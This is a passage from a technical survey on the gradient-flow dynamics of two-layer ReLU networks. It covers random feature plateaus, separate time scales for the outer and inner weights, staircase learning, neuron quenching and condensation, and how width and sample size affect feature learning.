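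A rough calculation of the outer weights keeps the constant and linear parts of the ReLU kernel and treats the higher-degree parts as if they were unrelated from one neuron to the next. By this estimate, for 200 neurons in 100 dimensions, the random feature model's final loss is about 30% of its starting loss, the typical outer weight is about 0.05, and the largest is about 0.14. In 100 dimensions, an outer weight of about 0.1 is enough for a neuron's two layers to move at similar speeds, even though it is far below the coefficient of 10 in the earlier example.

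The timing of the separation fits the mechanism, but it is weak evidence that large outer weights in particular cause it. The random feature model's loss cannot fall below its plateau, so any process that lets the network improve on fixed features would make the loss curves separate near that level, unless it acted earlier.

The circle experiment gives more specific evidence because it compares individual neurons. The target is the average of σ(b·x) over all unit vectors b in the plane of the first two coordinates, which equals the length of the input's projection onto that plane divided by π. Ma and colleagues trained 100 neurons on this target in 100 dimensions, again with unlimited data.

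Ma and colleagues then solved Hã = h for ã, the outer weights that the random feature model would reach if it trained forever. Some of these weights were much larger than the rest. The neurons with relatively large weights in this solution roughly matched those that later grew in the full network. Ma and colleagues also plotted the largest outer weights of both models over time and found that the models separated when some outer weights became large.

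Although the random feature solution does not account for how the inner weights will move, it roughly forecasts which neurons will grow. The mechanism predicts this, since neurons with larger outer weights at the plateau turn faster and get a head start. Ma and colleagues show this approximate match for one typical run, but do not give a correlation or count how many neurons the forecast gets wrong.

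A neuron may have a large outer weight because it already points in a useful direction, and that direction alone could explain why the neuron grows. The rough calculation for the single-neuron target gives a correlation of about 0.8 between a neuron's outer weight at the plateau and the cosine of its angle to the target. The circle experiment has the same confound, because neurons closer to the plane overlap more with the target. Both explanations can be true, since good alignment raises the outer weight and the outer weight speeds up the turning, but we cannot tell from the experiment how much each contributes.

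One could test whether large outer weights drive the separation by stopping training at the plateau, multiplying one neuron's outer weight by a factor s and dividing its inner weights by s. The network's function, its residual and the neuron's direction would stay the same, and the network would still be at a plateau. But the neuron's turning speed, |a_k|‖g_k‖/‖b_k‖, would change by a factor of s². If outer weights drive the separation, doubling one should make that neuron turn four times as fast, and shrinking all the large ones should delay the separation. Ma and colleagues did not try this or any other intervention on the outer weights.

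The targets also limit how far the results extend. Ma and colleagues call their study "numerical and phenomenological" and use only made-up target functions, most of which a few neurons can approximate well. A later survey, *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020), calls the single-neuron dynamics quite representative for such targets. This claim does not cover networks trained on real data, and Ma and colleagues list practical datasets as an open question.

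### Why some targets need enormous coefficients

In the experiments, the random feature model stops with some error because it has only 100 or 200 features. For some targets, no reasonable number of features would be enough. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* proves this for a single ReLU neuron with an offset, σ(w*·x + b*), when the inputs are Gaussian.

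In the theorem, w* has length d³ and the offset b* can be as large as about 6d⁴. If a weighted sum of m random features approximates this neuron with a mean squared error of at most 1/50, then with high probability

m × max_k |a_k| ≥ exp(cd)/(200d⁴)

for some constant c > 0. Either the number of features or the largest outer weight must therefore grow exponentially with the input dimension. The features may be ReLU neurons with random directions, but they may also be the outputs of a deep untrained network, as long as they are not exponentially large themselves. *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* also extends the bound to any features drawn from a fixed distribution, although the proof then guarantees only that at least one hard target neuron exists.

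The paper introduces the idea with a linear example in which the target is w*·x, with w* of length 1, and the features are linear functions with random directions. With at most d/2 features, the model can produce only linear functions whose weight vectors lie in a random subspace of dimension at most d/2. The vector w* almost certainly has a large component outside this subspace, so the mean squared error is at least ¼ whatever the outer weights are.

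The proof for the ReLU uses a wave:

1. Adding about 6d² ReLU neurons that share one direction but have different offsets produces a function that oscillates along that direction, much like a sine wave.
2. If the direction of the wave is random, its correlation with any fixed function is exponentially small in d. There are so many nearly unrelated directions in high dimensions that no fixed function can match more than a tiny fraction of the waves.
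3. A weighted sum of m random features therefore has a correlation with the wave of at most about m × max_k |a_k| times an exponentially small number. To approximate the wave, the sum needs a substantial correlation, so m or the outer weights must be exponentially large.
4. If random features could approximate every ReLU neuron in the sum cheaply, adding those approximations would give a cheap approximation of the wave. At least one of the neurons must therefore be hard to approximate.
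5. Rotating the inputs and the random directions together changes nothing, so the same offset is hard for every direction of w*.

Under gradient flow from zero, the outer weights grow no faster than the typical size of the target times the square root of training time. By the approximation result above, a random feature model with only polynomially many features would need exponentially large outer weights to approximate the target, so gradient flow would take exponentially long to reach them.

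Even unlimited training time would not be enough for some of these targets. The paper conjectured that the condition on the size of the outer weights was unnecessary, and *Approximate is Good Enough* (Kamath, Montasser and Srebro, 2020) proved it. For Gaussian inputs and ReLU neurons whose weights and offsets are at most polynomially large, it shows that no distribution over fewer than exponentially many features works for every target neuron, even with arbitrarily large outer weights. Changing how the random directions are chosen does not generally avoid such limits. *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs* (2021) proves lower bounds on the number of features for every distribution of directions that treats the input coordinates alike.

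None of these theorems explains the plateau in the single-neuron experiment, where the target had a weight vector of length 1 and no offset. A neuron with weights of length d³ has very large outputs, so an error of 1/50 is tiny by comparison. The proof can be adapted to shorter weight vectors, but then rules out only smaller errors.

The neuron in the experiment is much easier to approximate with moderate accuracy. In high dimensions, its constant, linear and quadratic parts make up about 98% of its mean square. There are about 5,000 independent quadratic functions in 100 dimensions, so a random feature model with several times that many features could remove most of the loss. A model with 200 features cannot, and the remaining error keeps changing the inner weights of the full network.

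## A solvable case with a fast outer layer

In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, a neuron's outer weight and its alignment with the target rise together, so it is hard to tell which drives the other. Berthier, Montanari and Zhou (2024) calculated both quantities in *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* for an idealised network whose outer layer trains much faster than its inner layer. Their solution gives the height of the random feature plateau, when the network leaves it, and how large the weights are then.

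### The model

The inputs are random vectors with d independent standard Gaussian coordinates. The target is φ(u·x), where u is an unknown vector of length 1, called the hidden direction, and φ is a function of one variable. The network is

f(x) = (1/m) Σ_k a_k σ(b_k·x).

Each b_k starts as a random unit vector, and the training rule keeps its length at 1, so only its direction changes. The outer weights start at random values of order 1. Both layers follow gradient flow on the population loss, but the outer layer trains 1/ε times faster, where ε is small.

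The factor 1/m is the mean-field scaling, under which the two layers would move at similar speeds if ε were not small. Choosing a small ε imposes the gap in speed that a wide conventional network has without it. Berthier and colleagues let d and m go to infinity before making ε small.

The overlap of neuron k with the hidden direction is s_k = b_k·u, the cosine of the angle between them. In d dimensions a random b_k has an overlap of about 1/√d, so every overlap starts at zero in the limit d → ∞.

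Any reasonable function of a standard Gaussian variable z splits into a constant, a linear, a quadratic and higher parts that are uncorrelated with one another:

φ(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z + φ₂(z² − 1)/√2 + …

These are the Hermite polynomials, scaled to have mean square 1. The activation σ also expands in these polynomials, with coefficients σ₀, σ₁, σ₂ and so on. For the ReLU, the first three coefficients are about 0.40, 0.50 and 0.28.

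The part of degree l in neuron k correlates with the target only through the target's own part of degree l, and the correlation is proportional to s_k^l. A similar formula holds between two neurons, with b_j·b_k in place of s_k. In a very wide network in high dimensions, b_j·b_k is close to s_j s_k, because the components perpendicular to u are nearly independent and almost orthogonal. The loss then becomes

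L = ½ Σ_l R_l², where R_l = φ_l − σ_l × (average of a_k s_k^l over the neurons).

R_l is the part of degree l that the network has yet to fit. The weights obey

ε da_k/dt = σ₀R₀ + σ₁R₁s_k + σ₂R₂s_k² + …

ds_k/dt = a_k(1 − s_k²)(σ₁R₁ + 2σ₂R₂s_k + …).

Each neuron now has only two numbers, a_k and s_k, and the input dimension has dropped out.

### An exact random feature plateau

If we freeze the inner weights, every overlap stays at zero. The average of a_k s_k^l is then zero for every l above 0, so the random feature model can fit only the constant part. The average outer weight approaches φ₀/σ₀ at the rate σ₀²/ε, and the loss stops at exactly

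½(φ₁² + φ₂² + …).

On this plateau every outer weight has shifted by the same amount and is still of order 1. In the circle experiment, by contrast, some of the random feature model's final outer weights were much larger than the rest.

This numerical example uses the functions from Gerbelot and Mourrat's simulations. The activation has coefficients 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, the first two nearly equal to the ReLU's, and the target has coefficients 1, 2 and 1. The outer weights start uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The loss starts at 3, and the random feature plateau is 2.5. With ε = 0.0001, the constant part of the error shrinks by a factor of e every 0.0006 units of time, so the random feature model has essentially converged by t = 0.003.

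In a finite dimension this plateau ends, because the starting overlaps are not quite zero. A direct calculation shows that a very wide random feature model learns the linear part over a time of about εd/σ₁². In the example this is 0.04 for d = 100 and 4 for d = 10,000. The full network, as shown below, needs about 0.04 whatever the dimension. The plateau therefore distinguishes the random feature model from the full network only when d is well above 100.

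### How the network learns the linear part

In the full network, the overlaps move away from zero. Once the network has fitted the constant part, R₀ is close to zero and R₁ is still close to φ₁, so s_k changes at the rate σ₁φ₁a_k. If σ₁φ₁ is positive, neurons with positive outer weights turn towards u and those with negative outer weights turn away. The nonzero overlap then feeds back into the outer weight through the term σ₁R₁s_k.

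The constant part reacts faster than anything else and holds the average outer weight near φ₀/σ₀. What can grow is each neuron's deviation from this average. Let δ_k be the starting outer weight of neuron k minus the starting average, and let V be the variance of the starting outer weights. To leading order, every neuron follows the same pair of growth factors A and S:

a_k = φ₀/σ₀ + A(t) δ_k and s_k = S(t) δ_k.

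The factors start at A = 1 and S = 0 and satisfy

ε dA/dt = σ₁S(φ₁ − σ₁V A S)

dS/dt = σ₁A(φ₁ − σ₁V A S).

While the product A S is small, the brackets equal φ₁ and the solution is

A = cosh(σ₁φ₁t/√ε) and S = √ε sinh(σ₁φ₁t/√ε).

Both factors soon grow exponentially at the rate σ₁φ₁/√ε (taking σ₁φ₁ as positive).

Multiplying the first equation by A and the second by S makes the right-hand sides equal, so

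εA² − S² = ε

at all times. Training fixes the length of b_k here, so the earlier conservation law for ‖b_k‖² − a_k² does not apply, but this one has a similar origin. It means that S is close to √ε A once A is large.

Growth stops when the brackets reach zero, that is, when σ₁V A S = φ₁. Substituting S = √ε A gives the final sizes:

A = √(φ₁/(σ₁V)) × ε^(−1/4) and S = √(φ₁/(σ₁V)) × ε^(1/4).

The exponential reaches order ε^(−1/4) when σ₁φ₁t/√ε is about ¼ log(1/ε), so the time is

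t = √ε log(1/ε) / (4σ₁φ₁).

For ε = 0.0001, we have √ε = 0.01 and log(1/ε) = 9.21. In the example, σ₁φ₁ = 1, so the formula gives t = 0.023. The table shows both stages of the example, and we treat the quadratic part of the target as untouched by training.

| Time | Constant part still missing | Outer-weight factor A | Overlap factor S | Linear part learned | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 20% | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.01% | 2.52 |
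| 0.003 | 0.8% | 1.05 | 0.003 | 0.03% | 2.50 |
| 0.010 | under 0.01% | 1.5 | 0.012 | 0.15% | 2.49 |
| 0.023 | under 0.01% | 5.0 | 0.049 | 2% | 2.42 |
| 0.042 | under 0.01% | 24 | 0.24 | 48% | 1.04 |
| 0.060 | under 0.01% | 34 | 0.34 | 97% | 0.50 |

At t = 0.023 the network has learned only 2% of the linear part. The formula is the leading term for very small ε and marks the start of the drop. The full leading-order solution of Berthier and colleagues puts the halfway point at

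√ε [log(1/ε) + 2 log(4φ₁/(σ₁V))] / (4σ₁φ₁),

which is 0.042 here. The second logarithm does not depend on ε, so it becomes negligible as ε shrinks, but at ε = 0.0001 it accounts for nearly half of the total. The table also leaves out a slow drift common to all the overlaps, which reaches about 0.1. In Gerbelot and Mourrat's simulations, a similar approximation has a visible error in the linear stage at ε = 0.001 and a smaller one at 0.0001.

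The random feature model saturates at about t = 0.003, but the network's loss does not clearly fall below the plateau until about t = 0.02. A faster outer layer makes this shared plateau last longer relative to the time needed to learn the constant part. In the 200-neuron experiment, by contrast, the loss curves separated at about the time of saturation.

In this case, the outer weights are not yet large when the network reaches the plateau. They and the overlaps then grow together through the feedback described in the previous section, and neither grows first. Neurons may turn only slightly toward the hidden direction. A neuron with an overlap of 0.35 is still at 70 degrees to it, but its large outer weight makes up for the poor alignment. As ε goes to zero, the overlaps at the end of the linear stage also go to zero, while the outer weights grow without limit.

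The growth needs a spread in the starting outer weights. If they all start at the same value, as with β = 0, then V = 0 and every neuron in the infinite-dimensional model behaves identically. The network then learns the linear part over a time that does not shrink with ε. In a real network, the starting overlaps of about 1/√d differ between neurons and can start the growth instead, so the formulas above do not directly apply to the runs that started from β = 0.

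### What has a proof

Berthier and colleagues derived these stages using matched asymptotic expansions. They solved a simplified system in each time window and joined the solutions where the windows overlap. This method is standard in applied mathematics but does not bound the error.

In July 2026 Gerbelot and Mourrat supplied the bounds. They took the explicit solution for the average outer weight and the two growth factors, and proved that the weights stay inside a narrow tube around it whose width changes with time. The tube stays narrow up to any fixed multiple of √ε log(1/ε), once ε is small enough. It follows that the network learns the constant part within a time of order ε log(1/ε). For any c > 0, it learns any given fraction of the linear part, short of all of it, by the time

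(1/(4σ₁φ₁) + c) √ε log(1/ε),

again for small enough ε. The constant in the predicted time is therefore correct. On a somewhat longer time of the same order, the relative error in the linear part falls to ε^(1/4).

The proof assumes that every coefficient of the activation and the target is positive. This excludes the ReLU, whose cubic coefficient is zero. A ReLU network in this model can therefore never fit the cubic part of a target. Berthier and colleagues nevertheless simulated their reduced equations with ReLU neurons and a quadratic target. With 10 neurons, the constant, linear and quadratic parts appeared in that order. The stages overlapped at ε = 0.001 and were well separated at ε = 0.000001.

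### The quadratic part

Berthier and colleagues conjectured when the network learns the higher-degree parts. They assumed that while it learns the part of degree l, only the terms of that degree matter, and the earlier stages matter only through the size of the weights they leave behind. They solved this simplified system rigorously. If it describes the full network, the part of degree l (for l of at least 2) appears at a time of order ε^(1/(2l)), when the larger outer weights have reached order ε^(−l/(2l+2)) and the overlaps order ε^(1/(2l+2)).

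For the quadratic part, this gives a time of order ε^(1/4), outer weights of order ε^(−1/3) and overlaps of order ε^(1/6). At ε = 0.0001, the time scale is 0.1, the weight scale is 22 and the overlap scale is 0.22, compared with a weight scale of 10 and an overlap scale of 0.1 for the linear part. The two stages are barely distinct at this value, and later stages are even closer together on a logarithmic scale. Berthier and colleagues found the cubic and higher stages hard to observe in simulations because observing them would require a far smaller ε.

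Gerbelot and Mourrat showed that the assumption behind the conjecture fails for the quadratic part. After the linear stage, R₀ is at most of order √ε and R₁ at most of order ε^(1/4). The equation for the outer weights divides these small errors by ε, so the resulting forces can be as large as the one from the quadratic part.

The simplified system shows why small errors in the constant and linear parts matter. In the example, the quadratic force σ₂φ₂s_k²/ε is positive for every neuron, whatever the sign of its overlap. If it acted alone, it would increase all the outer weights, and the network would lose the constant part it had already fitted. The small errors prevent this by producing opposing forces.

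Gerbelot and Mourrat therefore replaced the simplified system with one in which two time-dependent multipliers hold the averages of a_k and of a_k s_k exactly at their learned values. They proved that this constrained system approximates the network's equations over times of order ε^(1/4), for as long as the weights stay within a fixed multiple of their size at the end of the linear stage.

The theorem drops all parts of degree 3 and higher, and it treats the quadratic force as constant instead of letting it weaken as the network fits the quadratic part. It also does not cover the larger weights needed to learn the quadratic part, so whether and when the network finishes this stage remains unproved. In simulations at ε = 0.00001 and 0.000001, the simplified system ran away much too early, while the constrained system stayed close to the true dynamics. The correction thus changes the equations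 and the predicted timing but does not refute the order of magnitude ε^(1/4).

In the linear stage, every neuron's deviation grows by the same factor, so the ratios between these deviations stay fixed. In the quadratic stage of the simulations, however, a small fraction of the neurons grew very large, while the rest changed in a way that preserved the constant and linear parts.

No theorem covers this pattern, but the simplified system suggests a reason for it. With only quadratic terms, a neuron's relative growth rate is proportional to its current outer weight. A neuron with twice the outer weight diverges in half the time, so a modest lead at the end of the linear stage grows very large. Ma and colleagues also saw a few neurons dominate in ReLU networks of finite width, though their setting imposes no speed ratio.

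### From the limit to a network of finite size

A conventional network has no factor 1/m and trains both layers at the same rate. Rewriting it in the form used here gives ε = 1/m², so ε = 0.0001 corresponds to 100 neurons. One unit of time in the model equals m units of conventional time, which turns the predicted time for the linear part into

log(m) / (2σ₁φ₁),

or 2.3 for 100 neurons in the example. This has the same logarithmic form as the time that Chen and colleagues proved for the first drop in loss from very small weights.

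The translation is only suggestive, because the theory holds ε fixed as the width goes to infinity, whereas ε = 1/m² shrinks. The theory also corresponds to initial outer weights of order 1/m, smaller than the usual 1/√m.

Even for a fixed ε, the proofs do not cover networks of practical size. Berthier and colleagues bound the gap between a finite network and the infinite limit by a multiple of 1/√d + 1/√m, but the multiplying factor grows exponentially. For ε = 0.0001 and t = 0.023, it is e raised to the power of a constant times 2.3 million. Gerbelot and Mourrat point out that the bound is informative only if both d and m grow exponentially with 1/ε, and their own theorems start from the infinite system.

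Simulations are much more encouraging. Berthier and colleagues compared the reduced equations with gradient descent on a ReLU network, for ε = 1 and ε = 0.001. The loss curves were similar with 10 neurons and much closer with 50.

The time scales above also assume the population loss. Berthier and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent on fresh samples, one per step, follows the same path if the steps are small enough. The number of samples is then proportional to d, with a constant that again grows exponentially as ε shrinks. The model does not cover repeated training on a fixed dataset, where a network can also fit noise.

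### When features turn before the loss moves

In the table above, the overlap factor grows sixteenfold between t = 0.003 and t = 0.023, while the loss falls by only 3%. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) prove a more extreme version of this in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*. Their network has σ(z) = z and many outputs, so each neuron has one outer weight per output. The outer weights start at zero, and the inner weight vectors start as random orthogonal vectors of length √(2ρ), with ρ very small. The inputs are whitened, meaning their coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal size on average.

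In this setting the best possible network is a fixed matrix, and its singular value decomposition splits it into directions of different strengths. The network's weights grow faster along stronger directions. While the output is still close to zero, the inner weights along a direction of strength c grow by the factor cosh(ct), and the outer weights grow from zero in proportion to sinh(ct). By t = 1 the inner weights have grown 3.8-fold along a direction of strength 2, but only 1.1-fold along one of strength 0.5. These factors do not depend on ρ, so the directions that the network represents line up with those of the best matrix over a time of order 1, however small the starting weights are.

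The output is a product of the two layers, so along a direction of strength c it is only of order ρe^(2ct). It reaches its target c at about

t = log(1/ρ) / (2c).

With ρ = 10⁻⁸, this is 9.2 for a direction of strength 1 and 18.4 for one of strength 0.5. The loss stays close to its starting value until the strongest directions reach their targets. Martin and colleagues prove that these two phases occur in the limit where the input dimension, the output dimension and the width grow in proportion and ρ then goes to zero. In their simulations with d = 500 and 375 neurons, the alignment curves for different small values of ρ coincided at times of order 1, but the loss began to fall later each time they reduced ρ.

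Someone who compared the network's loss curve with that of a version with frozen inner weights could date the separation too late. In the frozen version, the outer weights learn at the rate 2ρ, which at ρ = 10⁻⁸ takes about 50 million units of time. Both loss curves are flat at first and differ visibly only when the network's loss begins to fall. If the strongest direction has strength 1, that happens near t = 9, although the inner weights turned at around t = 1. Comparing the two models' outputs would not help much either, because both are close to zero. Detecting the separation when it happens would require tracking the directions of the inner weights.

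The size of this effect depends on the initial weights. In the standard setting the inner weight vectors start with length 1, so the outer layer starts learning at once and the loss has no initial plateau. The silent phase that Martin and colleagues describe occurs only when both layers start with small weights. Their network can represent only linear functions, and they analyse the training loss but not performance on new data.

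## Which neurons grow after the separation

In the 200-neuron run of Ma and colleagues, with a single ReLU neuron as the target, only two neurons contributed significantly to the final function, and the outer weights of the other 198 decayed towards zero. Ma and colleagues call the few neurons that grow "activated" and the rest "background" or "quenched". Physicists use "quenched" for a quantity frozen at a random value. The word fits because a neuron's inner weights almost stop moving when its outer weight is close to zero.

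From other random starts, too, only a few neurons grew, and some of them later faded again.

### Why most neurons fade

At the plateau, the outer weights give the best fit that the fixed features allow. If one neuron then turns to point along the target direction and contributes cσ(x₁), the other neurons only have to fit the remaining (1 − c)σ(x₁). The best outer weights depend linearly on the function being fitted, so the outer weight of each other neuron shrinks to 1 − c times its plateau value.

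The residual shrinks by the same factor as the background neurons' outer weights, 1 − c. A background neuron's turning speed is proportional to the product of the two, so it is multiplied by (1 − c)². At c = 0.9, a typical outer weight has dropped from about 0.05 to 0.005, and the background neurons turn at about 1% of their former speed. This estimate assumes that their outer weights keep up with the changing optimum. It shows how a small lead can become permanent, because the leading neurons reduce the residual that the others need in order to turn.

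The conservation law for each neuron determines the final lengths. A quenched neuron's inner weight vector returns to a length of about 1 but keeps the direction it had when it stopped turning. Two active neurons can fit σ(x₁) exactly only if both point along the first coordinate, because each ReLU neuron has a kink where its input changes sign and the target has only one kink. If each contributes half of the target, each ends with an outer weight of 0.46 and an inner vector of length 1.10.

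### The staircase

Fitting the circle target, an average of ReLU neurons pointing in every direction of a plane, requires more than one neuron. After the first phase, the loss of the 100-neuron network fell in steps. During a long flat stretch, most outer weights slowly shrank toward zero. Then a background neuron became active, its outer weight grew relatively fast, and the loss dropped. The second step had two more active neurons than the first, and the third had one more than the second.

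A few neurons can fit this target closely. One neuron in the plane, with the best outer weight, leaves 59% of the target's mean square unexplained. Two opposite neurons leave 19%, and three evenly spaced ones leave 0.2%. A single activation can therefore produce a large drop in the error, although the steps in a real run also depend on the background neurons' contribution.

The long waits follow from the feedback between a neuron's outer weight and its direction. In the earlier two-variable model of a turning neuron, with a mean square feature κ of 0.05 and a sideways pull γ of 0.025, small deviations grow at a rate of about 0.010. When the pull is much weaker than κ, the rate is close to γ²/κ. Reducing the pull tenfold lowers the rate to 0.00012, and deviations then take about 18,000 units of time to grow tenfold, instead of 220. Less error remains to turn the neurons during later flat stretches,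 so those stretches should tend to last longer.

This growth barely reduces the loss until the end, because for small deviations the reduction is proportional to the square of the deviation. A neuron that has covered a tenth of the distance has produced roughly 1% of the drop.

### The reduced equations

Ma and colleagues wrote simpler equations for the second phase. These equations treat the background neurons' outer weights as already at their optimum, because those weights move much faster than the neurons' inner weights.

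Let A be the set of active neurons, B the set of background neurons, and f_A the part of the output that comes from A. At each moment, the background outer weights take the values that minimise the average over x of

[f_A(x) + Σ_{k in B} a_k σ(b_k·x) − f*(x)]²,

where f* is the target. The inner weights of both groups follow the usual gradient equation, with these optimal values in place of the true background outer weights. The active neurons' outer weights also follow their usual equation. If A is empty and the inner weights are frozen, only the random feature model's best fit remains. The fast-outer-layer model in the previous section speeds up every neuron's outer weight, whereas here only the background weights adjust instantly.

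Ma and colleagues compared the two sets of equations on the loss and on the outer weight of a neuron that moved from the background to the active group. The reduced equations agreed well with the real run except when new neurons became active.

The two-variable model may explain why. If the outer weight always sits at its optimum, the growth rate is exactly γ²/κ. This is 0.2% above the true rate for a pull of 0.0025 and 21% above it for a pull of 0.025. The approximation is worse when a neuron grows fast because the outer weight then lags behind its moving optimum. The reduced equations also take the two groups as given, so whoever uses them has to decide when a growing neuron counts as active.

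### Targets that need many neurons

Ma and colleagues tested whether the number of active neurons follows the target by training networks of 50 and 100 neurons on a target made of 40 ReLU neurons with random directions and equal outer weights. Both networks tended towards solutions with close to 40 active neurons. The 100-neuron run is the better evidence, since the 50-neuron network has only ten more neurons than the target. Neurons became active more continuously than with the circle target, so the steps in the loss were less pronounced.

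The "surface" target spreads its weight over a much larger set, averaging σ(b·x) over all unit vectors b in the first 50 of 100 coordinates. Training 100 neurons on it still produced two phases and some quenching, but the neurons did not divide into active and background groups, and all of them changed smoothly.

This target is proportional to the length of the input's projection onto those 50 coordinates. That length hardly varies in high dimensions, so a constant accounts for about 99.5% of the target's mean square. The rest depends equally on all 50 coordinates, and a network needs at least 50 neurons to match its quadratic part exactly. A network of 100 neurons has only twice that minimum. A much wider one might still develop a background group, but Ma and colleagues report only the 100-neuron run.

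Sparsity in these experiments depended on the target. Gradient descent found a solution with a few active neurons when a few could represent the function, used about 40 when the target had 40, and did not single out a small group when the target needed many.

### Staircases from small initial weights

Most theory of staircase learning assumes very small initial weights in both layers. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) approximates training from such a start by two alternating steps. During a flat stretch, each dormant neuron turns towards a direction in which its output correlates strongly with the remaining error. The first dormant neuron to reach a size of order 1 becomes active, and the active neurons then reduce the loss together until they reach a minimum. Active neurons can become dormant again, as in the runs of Ma and colleagues.

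This approximation also predicts how long a flat stretch lasts. For a ReLU neuron whose two layers have equal size s, let c be the average product of the remaining error and the neuron's feature, computed with an inner vector of length 1. Once the neuron has aligned, it grows at rate c and takes time log(1/s)/c to reach order 1, so halving c doubles the wait. For a background neuron in the two-variable model, halving a weak pull quadruples the wait, because the inner vector has length about 1 and the tiny outer weight turns it only slowly. In a dormant neuron with two equally small layers, the inner vector is small enough to turn faster, so the neuron can align long before it affects the loss.

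Kunin and colleagues prove that their approximation becomes exact as the initial weights shrink to zero for diagonal linear networks, in which each neuron receives one input coordinate. They leave the general case open and note that loss curves in practice do not always have visible steps.

*Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) gives the first rigorous proof of this kind of learning for ReLU networks. It assumes that the training inputs are perpendicular to one another and that each neuron starts with inner and outer weights of the same tiny size s. As s goes to zero, the network jumps between saddles, points where the loss has zero slope but is not at a minimum. One neuron grows at each jump, fits every training point on which it is active, and then stays fixed.

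An algorithm computes the jump times without training the network. A dormant neuron responds only to unfitted points on which it is active and whose targets have the same sign as its outer weight. If it has q such points, all with targets of size 1, it grows at rate √q/n. With n = 64 and q = 16, it becomes active after 16 log(1/s) units of time, unless another neuron fits those points first. Town and colleagues tested the algorithm on six neurons and 64 points in 64 dimensions, and the loss dropped at the predicted times.

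The theorem covers widths from about log n up to an exponential function of n. The squared length of the final weight vector is of order √n, which is within a constant factor of the smallest possible for an exact fit. Perpendicular inputs simplify the problem greatly, because the inner weights can change the output on one point without affecting the others. The circle experiment has unlimited data, so its inputs cannot all be perpendicular to one another. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proving saddle-to-saddle learning throughout training as an open problem, especially for deeper networks.

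*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) explains why a flat stretch can correspond to a narrower network. If a network is at a point of zero slope, adding a neuron with all its weights at zero gives a wider network that computes the same function and also has zero slope. For the ReLU, the same is true if the new neuron is a rescaled parallel copy of an existing neuron and shares its output.

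The flat stretches in the circle run only approximately fit this description. A background neuron's inner vector always has length at least 1, so its outer weight stops moving only when its feature has zero correlation with the remaining error. Together, the background neurons still fit whatever their features allow, as the reduced equations require.

Zhang and colleagues find that large random initial weights generally produce no staircase. But in linear networks they also found runs with a fast initial drop followed by plateaus, as in the circle run. Those runs started from large weights with a special low-rank structure. The random inner vectors that Ma and colleagues use have no such structure, so the similar curves may have different causes.

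The stepwise fall in error may also stop before the error reaches zero. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) reports that, in networks without bias terms, training from 10% to 30% of random starts converged on a plateau with duplicate neurons.

Features in ReLU networks can change while the loss is nearly flat, as they do in the linear networks of Martin and colleagues. Kumar (2026), in *Awakening of the Buddha*, trained ReLU networks from small weights on targets that depend on a few hidden directions. For one target with two hidden directions, Kumar used an alignment score that reaches 1 only when the network has found both. Averaged over 50 starts, the score rose from 0.028 to 0.986 in 200 updates, while the loss stayed near its initial value of 1. Refitting only the outer weights, under a fixed limit on their size, would have given an error of 0.829 at the start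 and 0.455 after those updates. Kumar proves a similar gap between features and loss for a restricted family of targets that does not include this one.

### Condensation

Networks can also become effectively narrow when their neurons gather around a few directions. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (Xu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) defines condensation as the tendency of neurons in one layer to form groups with similar outputs. ReLU neurons whose inner vectors point in the same direction act as one neuron, so a wide network can compute the function of a narrow one.

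Quenching also produces a narrow network, but the surplus neurons can keep their scattered directions because their outer weights are almost zero. Someone who looked only at directions could miss the sparsity in the single-neuron run, and someone who counted large outer weights could think a condensed network uses all its neurons. Weighting each direction by |a_k|‖b_k‖ avoids both mistakes.

The two patterns also develop at different times. Chen and colleagues find that neurons with small initial weights gather during the first flat stretch, before the loss has fallen much. The weights separate again later, as the loss leaves its second plateau. In an example from the overview, 100 ReLU neurons with initial weights of about 0.0001 learned a target with four kinks, and they gathered around more directions as training went on. The number of activated neurons also grows in the circle run, but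 they emerge from features that were spread out from the start.

With weight decay, neurons can condense long after the network has fitted the data. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 200-neuron ReLU network from large initial weights on four points in one dimension. The training loss reached its minimum at epoch 447, when the neurons' directions were still widely scattered. The weights then shrank until about epoch 16,000. The directions gathered into tight groups only after that, and the learned function came close to the target.

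As in Tian's experiment, the residual that weight decay leaves keeps turning the neurons. A neuron with a positive outer weight turns towards a nearby direction in which its feature correlates most strongly with outputs that are too low. With n training points in one dimension, this correlation has at most 4n peaks and troughs, which limits the directions where neurons can gather. As the weights shrink, the residual grows and pulls the neurons more strongly towards these directions. Once the weights settle in size, these directions move slowly enough for nearby neurons to approach them exponentially fast. The proof of the last step assumes that each neuron's inner and outer weights have equal size and that the same training points keep activating it.

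Weight decay also shrinks both layers of any neuron that is inactive on every training point. In the runs of Ma and colleagues, which had no weight decay, a quenched neuron kept an inner vector of length about 1. A network trained with weight decay can still be wider than the target requires. In further experiments, Xu and colleagues found more condensed directions than the target contained, and their analysis does not show that the directions match the target's.

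## How width and sample size decide whether the network separates

The inner weight vectors turn only if some error remains once the outer weights have grown. With many more neurons than training points, the random feature model fits every point quickly and with small outer weights. The error then vanishes before any inner weight vector has turned noticeably, so the trained network is effectively a random feature model. If there are far fewer neurons than points, fixed features cannot fit the data, so some error remains and the inner weight vectors begin to turn. This rule assumes that the outer weights start at or near zero and that training uses no weight decay.

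### A rough model of the crossover

A random-matrix example shows how sharp the rule is. The features are independent Gaussian numbers with mean square 1, and each of the n = 200 training points has an independent random target, also with mean square 1. The best fit leaves a fraction 1 − m/n of the squared error when m is below n, and none when m is n or more. The slowest-shrinking part of the error decays at a rate of about (√m − √n)²/n, except very close to m = n. The final outer-weight vector has a mean squared length of m/(n − m − 1) for m below n − 1 and n/(m − n − 1) for m above n + 1.

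| Width m | Squared error that never goes away | Rate of the slowest part that does | Typical final outer weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 96% | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| 30 | 85% | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 150 | 25% | 0.02 | 0.14 |
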